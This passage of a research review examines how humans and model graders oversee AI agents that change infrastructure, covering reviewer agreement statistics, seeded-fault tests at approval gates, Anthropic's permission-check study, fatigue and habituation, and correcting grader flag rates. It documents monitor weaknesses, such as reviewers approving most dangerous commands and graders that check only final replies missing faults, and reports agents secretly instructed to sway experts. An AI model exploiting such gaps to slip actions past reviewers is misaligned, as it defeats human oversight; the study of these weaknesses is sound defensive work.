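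Kappa is also unstable with so few unsafe verdicts. If A had agreed with B about one more unsafe run, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.48. Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa, and have a third person read every run that either reviewer called unsafe. They can also add runs with known harm to test whether reviewers agree about them, but should report that agreement separately, because a different mix of runs changes kappa.

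In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed more often on one agent's runs than on another's (98.6% versus 97.7%), but kappa was lower for the first agent (0.86 versus 0.88). The verdicts on the first agent must have been more lopsided, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) reports a larger gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two raters scored a Kubernetes agent's diagnoses of ten injected faults for correctness, evidence and whether an engineer could carry out the recommended fix. They agreed on 25 of the 30 scores (83.3%), but kappa was only 0.36, which Senja and colleagues attribute to 85% of the scores being "fully met". Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided scores, was 0.81.

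AC1 is a reasonable addition, but it can be too high when reviewers are looking for rare harm. The careless reviewer who marked everything safe would have an AC1 of about 0.96 with reviewer B.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the reviewers are right. An on-call engineer settled the disputes in *ARGUS* and lowered four other scores that both reviewers had marked "fully met". In one case, the agent had recommended searching Amazon's image registry for an image that came from Docker Hub. No measure of agreement can reveal a mistake that both reviewers make, so whoever settles disputes should also read some of the runs on which they agreed.

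### Agreement in labelled sets of traces

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few datasets in which experts labelled side effects separately. Six web-agent researchers reviewed 1,302 traces and answered yes or no to whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. An agent that bought several irrelevant products would get a side-effect label even if it had also bought the right one.

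A second annotator checked one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases. The experts judged about 42% of this agent's runs successful, which would put kappa at roughly 0.78. That is good agreement, but Lù and colleagues report agreement only for success. When they used GPT-4o mini to look for side effects, the experts had labelled a side effect in only about 7% of the runs it flagged. The model may flag too many runs, but the experts may also have applied a vague question inconsistently. A second set of side-effect labels would help to settle this.

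Two other sets record why runs went wrong. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators labelled every failed run among 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. A language model helped with the annotation, but people decided the final labels. If both annotators began with the same suggestions from the model, these figures would overstate how much they would have agreed without it.

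For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students relabelled 50 unsafe traces. Their labels matched the final ones in 84.7% of cases for the type of harm, but in only 67.3% for the way the agent had failed. Because all 50 traces were already known to be unsafe, the exercise does not show whether the students would have agreed on which traces were unsafe. An infrastructure team would most need that agreement rate, and it cannot take one from these sets because none of them covers agents that change live infrastructure.

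### How the display of a trace affects reviewers

Reviewers can apply a good rubric only if they can find the relevant evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its results. The display listed every action, with summaries and screenshots, and many participants found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

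The second study tested shorter displays of finished runs. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

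For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this interface with the original display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

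| Measure | Original | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken, when participants found the error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence out of 7, when they missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48, and it came from participants no longer rejecting right answers when they used the new interface. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new interface they were also more confident about the errors they missed, which is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

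All three intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The tasks were also questions about websites, whose answers participants could look up again in a browser, whereas a reviewer cannot repeat a database deletion to see what it does.

The interface's design may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark if the trace listed it as met, even when it wasn't. An infrastructure team could still list the requirements and assumptions beside the trace, but it should base the check marks on the measured state of the system.

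### Engineers' ratings of incident agents

The people who resolved an incident usually know the most about its cause, and early studies asked them to judge language models' suggestions. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) selected 50 incidents from the previous two months so that the engineers would still remember them. Twenty-five of the engineers agreed to a 20- to 30-minute interview and rated the causes and repairs the models suggested. Those who agreed may have been more interested in such tools than the rest.

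In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), 18 incident owners scored the model's explanations of 28 incidents from 1 to 5. Many of the lowest scores went to incidents caused by a problem in another service. Excluding those incidents raised the average to 2.95, but an agent on call would have to handle them too. According to the paper, 58.3% of the remaining incidents scored "greater than 3" and 12.5% scored 1. With whole-number scores, the average can be 2.95 only if the 58.3% includes the 3s.

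Owners rated their own incidents in these studies, so it is unclear whether another engineer would have given the same scores. Later studies had several engineers rate reports. For *KRCA* (2026), five site reliability engineers, each with at least five years' experience, independently rated 30 failure reports. Their average scores for usefulness ranged from 4.00 to 4.20 out of 5. The engineers were therefore about equally generous on average, but they could still have disagreed about which reports were useful.

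In *OpsAgent* (2025), three on-call engineers rated reports on 150 production incidents for consistency, clarity, relevance and rationality, with averages between 4.0 and 4.7. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because a clear and coherent report can still name the wrong cause.

Senja and colleagues also interviewed six on-call engineers at the company where they tested their agent. All six used its diagnoses to form a first hypothesis but doubted its recommended fixes. The rubric scores were consistent with those doubts, since the only two "not met" scores were for fixes. Trust in an agent's diagnosis is therefore a poor reason to let it carry out the repair. However, the sample is small, and the engineers were assessing a tool their own company had developed.

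Ghosh and colleagues came closest to the full scoring procedure when they checked Diviner's model grader. Two experts independently scored a representative sample of investigations without knowing the agent's configuration or the grader's scores. They rated whether Diviner had found the exact cause, whether it had pointed in a useful direction and how well the evidence supported its claims. The experts settled their disagreements before anyone compared their scores with the grader's, and the team used any systematic errors to revise the rubric. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often the two experts agreed, so readers outside Meta cannot tell how consistent the experts' scoring was.

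## How often reviewers miss a fault

Two reviewers can overlook the same harmful command, so their agreement does not show how often either misses one. To measure that, testers must know in advance which commands are harmful, and the surest way to know is to plant some. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. The scanner occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they spotted it.

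### How to plant a fault

At an approval gate, a seeded fault could be a Terraform plan that replaces the orders database, a deletion aimed at production instead of staging, or a role with full administrative rights when the task needs only read access. For finished runs, testers can add a harmful step to a real trace, as long as they change the later outputs to match. Someone other than the person who wrote the fault should try to find it first. If an expert with plenty of time cannot find it from what is on the screen, the test measures what the screen shows rather than how well the reviewer checks it.

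The planted command must be unable to run. This is easy to ensure in a disposable environment, but at a live gate the fake prompt replaces a real one. The gate therefore has to discard the reviewer's answer to the fake command and then show them the real command, or the real one will run without review. A reviewer who rejects the fake should also learn at once that it was a test, before they call colleagues about an emergency.

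Testers have to compromise on how often to plant faults. If they plant one in every 100 prompts, they need 5,000 prompts to get 50 faults, which is about 42 hours of reviewing at 30 seconds each. Even then, if reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 45% to 74%. Planting one in every ten prompts would cut the work to about four hours, but reviewers would soon expect faults and look harder than they normally do. Testers should plant the faults at random points so that reviewers can't learn where to look.

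Rejecting a seeded fault counts as a hit, approving one counts as a miss, and rejecting a harmless command counts as a false alarm. Someone has to check that the rejected commands were harmless before counting false alarms, because an agent sometimes proposes a dangerous command that the testers did not seed.

Hits mean little without false alarms. Suppose reviewer A rejects 60% of the seeded faults and 2% of the harmless commands, while reviewer B rejects 80% and 15%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to say no with a measure called d′:

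d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A's d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3, and B's is 0.84 − (−1.04), or about 1.9. B catches more faults only because B is more willing to reject any command. If A also rejected 15% of harmless commands, A would catch about 90% of the faults, assuming that the normal curve describes both reviewers reasonably well.

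### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used a seeded fault to compare people with the automated check in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

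The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
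| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers in this study rarely caught the commands that the check missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the check, instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. Having testers review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

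Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate describes the group and not any individual. The rate would be the same if about one tester in seven caught nearly every fault or if every tester caught about one fault in seven. A company would choose its reviewers better in the first case and redesign the gate in the second. To distinguish the two, a study would need to give each tester several faults.

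People also did worse as the sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may well explain the decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. People who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth more often, in which case the late group would have contained more careless testers from the start.

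Fatigue also cannot account for most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

The comparison with the check needs more caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The real check plainly does not block everything, since one customer, the payroll company Gusto, found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure does not show how many of the denials were justified.

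The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no data of their own to lose, and any who guessed that the environment was disposable had little reason to worry about a destructive command. An engineer who would have to restore the orders database has a much stronger reason to read the prompt. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the deletion request at PocketOS identified its target only by a code. Reviewers might catch even fewer commands like that one. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands in a stream of prompts, but a poor estimate of how often infrastructure engineers do.

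This helps explain why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, despite having published such a low figure for human reviewers. The study tested people answering a long series of prompts about someone else's project, rather than engineers who stop to examine one important change to a system they know.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people cannot usefully confirm an action every few steps and that the check is an improvement, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more sceptical of Anthropic's separate claim that none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against its newest models with the check on, and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent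 test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed substantially more than Anthropic had reported.

### Defects that pass the tests

Reviewers can reject a dangerous command with one click, but they can find many faults only by investigating. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, run it, edit it or ask the agent about it before handing it over. The function had to pass supplied checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic behaviour.

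The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, where one result was missing because a participant did no work on their last task. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks. Those differences were large, as participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. An overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the testers choose, and two teams' rates are comparable only if both used the same faults.

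In the easiest task, the function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Few participants missed a defect because they skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, they did something beyond running the supplied checks. In 23 attempts, though, this extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40, they examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and 35 of these produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the participant did not see what the evidence meant. In four others, the participant recognised the defect, which would have been enough at an approval gate, but failed to fix it.

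Participants who missed a silent defect usually did not realize it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%). Average confidence hardly changed in the second round, even though everyone had seen their results by then. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which approvals need a second look. Time spent was more closely related to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

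Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the 11 attempts came from only six people. These counts add up to 13 of 35, but the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the extra resolved defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

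The percentages should not carry over to infrastructure engineers. Most participants described their Python as intermediate, the functions were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Participants could also run the code as often as they liked, which is not possible with a command that changes production.

The reviewers' type of mistake is more likely to carry over to infrastructure, where many checks pass for the wrong reason. For example, a reviewer who confirms that the new orders database is online and encrypted still doesn't know whether the orders are in it. Counting the orders in the old and new databases would be the equivalent of entering the charge and the refund.

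A company also cannot assume that engineers who review code carefully will review commands as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. That may be sensible for some types, such as reading an ordinary file, so the 61% is not a rate of negligence. But testers have to plant faults in the commands themselves, because a test of code review does not show how the same people behave when they approve commands.

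### Why people miss what is in front of them

Psychologists studied these failures in pilots, radar operators and airport screeners long before anyone had to approve an agent's commands. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can make people follow bad advice, or miss a problem because no alarm has gone off. The silent defects led to the second kind of error, since the checks passed and participants had no reason to look further. Wu and colleagues cite related research showing that people watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as developers usually are when a permission prompt interrupts them.

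Attention also declines during long periods of watching. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Approving an agent's commands is less monotonous, but it also requires staying alert for a rare event.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments by the same group suggest that searchers could still tell targets from clutter but needed more evidence before saying a target was present. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then fall together, while d′ stays similar. Anthropic's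 testers may likewise have needed more evidence to reject the late prompts than the early ones, or they may have stopped reading. Measuring the false-alarm rate for each part of the session would help to distinguish the two, because d′ would stay similar if testers had only become more reluctant to reject.

A test that plants faults in one prompt out of ten will overstate how well reviewers catch them at a gate where one command in 1,000 is harmful.

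Repetition also causes habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal they have seen many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research that found this effect with computer security warnings. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. These reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for changes written by people did not rise in the same projects over the same months.

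Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. The fall in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers also have less to say about changes they are happy with. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes waiting time, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading. The study cannot distinguish justified trust from carelessness without an independent measure of whether each change was good, which seeded faults would provide.

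### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands cannot reach anything important. Anthropic offers one to help avoid approval fatigue, but notes that somebody has to configure it for each new capability. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study supports limiting the number of prompts, subject to the reservation about which testers reached the late ones. But fewer prompts alone would achieve little. Even if every reviewer stayed as alert as the testers were early on, they might still approve five out of six dangerous commands. Teams would also have to put better information in each prompt or give reviewers more time to read it.

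Reviewers do better when they know the subject under review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven programmers were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Awareness of danger may not help either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, because these developers may have heard of more problems by using agents more. A company should still prefer that database changes be approved by someone who knows the database rather than someone who mainly knows the agent.

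Agents can persuade even experts. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced data analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for one option, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, accepting a good argument for a defensible option is not a failure of judgment. The experiment does not show that experts would approve something harmful.

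Forced checks make reviewers think before they can go on, often by asking for their own answer before they see the machine's. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice. But among the analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Asking for an answer first still records what the person thought before the agent influenced them, so an evaluation should score that answer separately from the final one.

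A forced check can also become routine. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants nearly always did some extra checking voluntarily, but a third of the time it was too generic to expose the defect. A checkbox labelled "I have reviewed this plan" would invite the same generic checking. For the orders database, the gate could instead require the reviewer to name every resource that the plan will destroy and enter the number of orders in each database. A reviewer who has not looked at the plan and the databases cannot easily do that, unless they ask the agent for the answers. Neither study tested a requirement like this, and it would be too slow for more than a few important changes.

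Older research supports short sessions. The performance of Mackworth's observers declined much less when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long unbroken runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Anthropic's results are based on the number of earlier prompts rather than minutes worked, so they support a limit on prompts per session more directly than a limit on time. During an outage, a handover also takes time because the new reviewer has to learn what has already happened.

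Telling people that accuracy matters, or paying them for it, may improve their accuracy less than managers expect. TecnoAndroid reports five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions with AI hints that were deliberately wrong. Participants could always say that they did not know. With the hints, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. Answering general-knowledge questions is very different from reviewing cloud infrastructure, but these participants had a personal stake in being right, which Anthropic's testers may have lacked.

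Seeded faults can train reviewers as well as measure them, if the reviewers learn what they missed. The rise from 28% to 51% in *Looks Fine to Me* is encouraging because it followed feedback on the first round. But every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Suspicion could also explain some of it, because one participant said the results made them think the tasks contained traps. Reviewers who expect traps may well stay careful as long as the traps keep coming, but the result for visible failures suggests that a single reminder wears off quickly. In Wolfe and colleagues' later experiments, short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find the rare targets that followed, so a few minutes of practice on seeded faults at the start of a shift might help reviewers.

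To find out whether feedback on seeded faults helps infrastructure reviewers, a company could give it to a random group of them and, some weeks later, test all its reviewers on unfamiliar faults. It should also count false alarms in both groups, in case the feedback only taught people to reject more commands.

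## Model graders checked against human labels

Having two people score every trace is too slow for an evaluation with thousands of runs, so many teams have people label a sample and a model grader score everything, then use the sample to judge how far to trust the grader. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how fully a set of test runs covers an agent's instructions, two people first label the sample independently to find out whether the rubric is clear enough for people to apply consistently. The grader then labels the same sample, and the researchers compare its labels with the human ones. They freeze the grader's prompt and evidence format and run it on the full set only after this comparison.

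### The nine questions in SREGym

In *SREGym*, an agent submits its diagnosis in its own words. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the diagnosis with the reference answer and answers nine yes-or-no questions, giving its evidence for each answer:

| Group | Does the diagnosis... |
|---|---|
| Localization | name the component where the fault began? distinguish it from components that failed as a result? avoid blaming a healthy component? |
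| Characterization | identify the mechanism, such as a wrong network port? give concrete details, such as the port number? avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | avoid blaming uninvolved components? include every component that contributed or suffered? describe the impact correctly? |

Each group counts for a third of the score, so the score is the share of "yes" answers. The pass mark is 7/9. A diagnosis that misses a whole group gets at most 6/9 and fails.

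A vague answer can still pass. In one problem, a component called user-service has the wrong network port. Suppose an agent reports only that user-service is broken and correctly describes which requests fail. It gets "no" for the mechanism and the details, but it can get "yes" for avoiding an unrelated type of fault, because it names no type. It would then score 7/9 and pass. If the agent had added that user-service was short of memory, it would have lost the point for avoiding an unrelated fault and failed. Requiring a "yes" on the mechanism question to pass would prevent this.

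The separate questions show where an agent went wrong. In the faulty-disk problem, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 (two of nine questions), and none earned a point for characterization.

### One expert and three graders

The *SREGym* team checked the grader on a sample of 100 diagnoses. A domain expert labelled them independently, and two other models graded them with the same checklist. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa:

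| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

*SREGym* interprets the 0.94 as a sign that verdicts depend mainly on the checklist rather than the choice of model. But replacing Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 raises the number of disagreements with the expert from 5 to 15, so the choice of model does matter.

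The high agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 may also come from shared mistakes. Every verdict is a pass or a fail, so the overlap between their disagreements with the expert can be calculated from the table. GPT-5.4 contradicted the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, but the two models differed from each other on only three, so all 12 of Kimi K2.5's disagreements must be among GPT-5.4's 15. If the two had contradicted the expert independently, they would have shared about two disagreements. The same arithmetic shows that all three models contradicted the expert on four diagnoses. Either the models made the same mistake on those four or the expert was wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from a single expert's labels.

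A second expert might well have disagreed with the first. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 traces of agents operating phones, with two to four students labelling each trace. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. Judging a short diagnosis against a reference answer may be easier than judging a whole trace, but without a second expert we can't tell whether 95% agreement is as good as a person would achieve.

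Other research supports the worry about shared errors, though on different material. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

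*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A unanimous vote of these three graders is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Choosing graders from different companies may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation across providers as within one. Adding weaker open models to the three frontier models made the errors more varied, but it lowered the accuracy of the majority vote on one dataset (from 93.3% to 91.5%) and raised it on the other (from 68.0% to 71.3%). A team that uses several graders should have people label some of the runs on which all the graders agree.

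Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the four agents that *SREGym* tested, including Claude Code. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output. Without noise, Claude Code led Codex in diagnosis by only seven runs out of 270. If the grader gets 5% of verdicts wrong, it makes about 13 errors per agent, so a slight bias towards its own style could explain the whole lead. The alternative graders have the same problem, since GPT-5.4 powers Codex and Kimi K2.5 powers the fourth agent. The team could test for this bias by reporting the grader's agreement with the expert separately for each agent.

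*SREGym* avoids this problem when it scores repairs. After the agent finishes, a program written for that task checks whether the fault is gone, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the application's processes and the cluster are healthy. The agent's prose doesn't affect the result. The program can still contain mistakes, but it treats the same system state the same way whichever agent produced it.

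Errors by the diagnosis grader affect results that combine the two scores. Repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. Some repairs that seemed to follow a wrong diagnosis may have followed a correct one that the grader marked wrong.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If a grader flags 8% of runs as harmful, the true rate could be higher or lower, because the grader misses some harmful runs and flags some harmless ones. A human-labelled sample supplies the two figures needed to correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good runs it leaves unflagged:

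true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the calculation is:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

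Of 5,000 runs, 200 are harmful, and the grader flags 160 of them. It also flags 240 of the 4,800 harmless runs, or 5%. That makes 400 flags, or 8% of all runs, and 60% of the flags are false alarms.

As harm becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a grader's flags. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable item in 1,000, so about half of its flags are wrong. A raw count of flags, such as the one *InfraBench* gives for dangerous commands, is therefore hard to interpret without human labels for a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

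When harm is rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to small changes in specificity. If the specificity in the example were 0.92 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 0.97 it would be 6.5%. A team would need a large sample to distinguish these values.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate. Suppose people label a random 250 of the 5,000 runs. At a true rate of 4%, they would find about ten harmful runs. If the grader flagged eight of those, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, but with ten cases the 95% confidence interval is 0.44 to 0.97. Across that range, the corrected rate falls from 7.7% to 3.3%, even if the specificity is exactly right.

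The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which accounts for both uncertainties, runs from 0 to about 8%. The team could instead use only the human labels. Its reviewers found ten harmful runs among 250, which gives an interval of about 2% to 7%. In this example, scoring all 5,000 runs with the grader and correcting the result gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven model graders against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was accurate enough for the corrected rate to be a better estimate than one from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

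A team can improve the correction by labelling more harmful runs than a random sample would contain. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, the 250 labelled runs in the example would include about 37 harmful ones instead of ten. Seeding faults is one way to get the extra harmful runs, provided the faults resemble the harm that agents actually cause.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how such a test can mislead. He inserted faults into correct runs by a simulated support agent. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, yet a grader that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of them. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was the same as for the clean originals, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero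 here. When he told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs.

If a grader flags nothing, no correction can produce a useful estimate from its results, because the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case with agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader flagged no defects in the conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

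The same formula works for pass rates, but *SREGym* does not report the figures needed to apply it. A kappa of 0.90 with 95% agreement implies that about half of the 100 diagnoses passed. If all five disagreements were wrong diagnoses that Sonnet 4.6 passed, it passes about 10% of wrong diagnoses, and Codex's reported pass rate of 70% would fall to 67% after correction. If all five were right diagnoses that it rejected, the corrected rate would be 78%. Reporting how many of the five disagreements went each way would narrow this range considerably.

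### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 and a tuned version, PPI++, in 2024. People label a random sample, the grader scores every run, and the team combines the results:

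estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people judge 5% of a sample of runs harmful, and the grader flags 10% of that sample but only 8% of all runs. The share of harmful runs is probably slightly higher in the sample than across all runs, so the overall estimate should be below 5%. If the grader is given a weight of λ = 0.4, the estimate is 5% + 0.4 × (8% − 10%) = 4.2%.

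PPI++ chooses the weight λ on the grader's labels that makes the estimate most precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a formula for this λ, which comes to about 0.4 for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 when 4% of runs are harmful. As the grader gets worse, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero when the grader is poor, which magnifies every error.

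With 250 human labels and 5,000 graded runs, PPI++ would narrow the margin of error from about 2.4 percentage points to 2.1, about as much as adding 100 human labels would. The gain is modest because the grader's false alarms far outnumber the additional harmful runs it finds.

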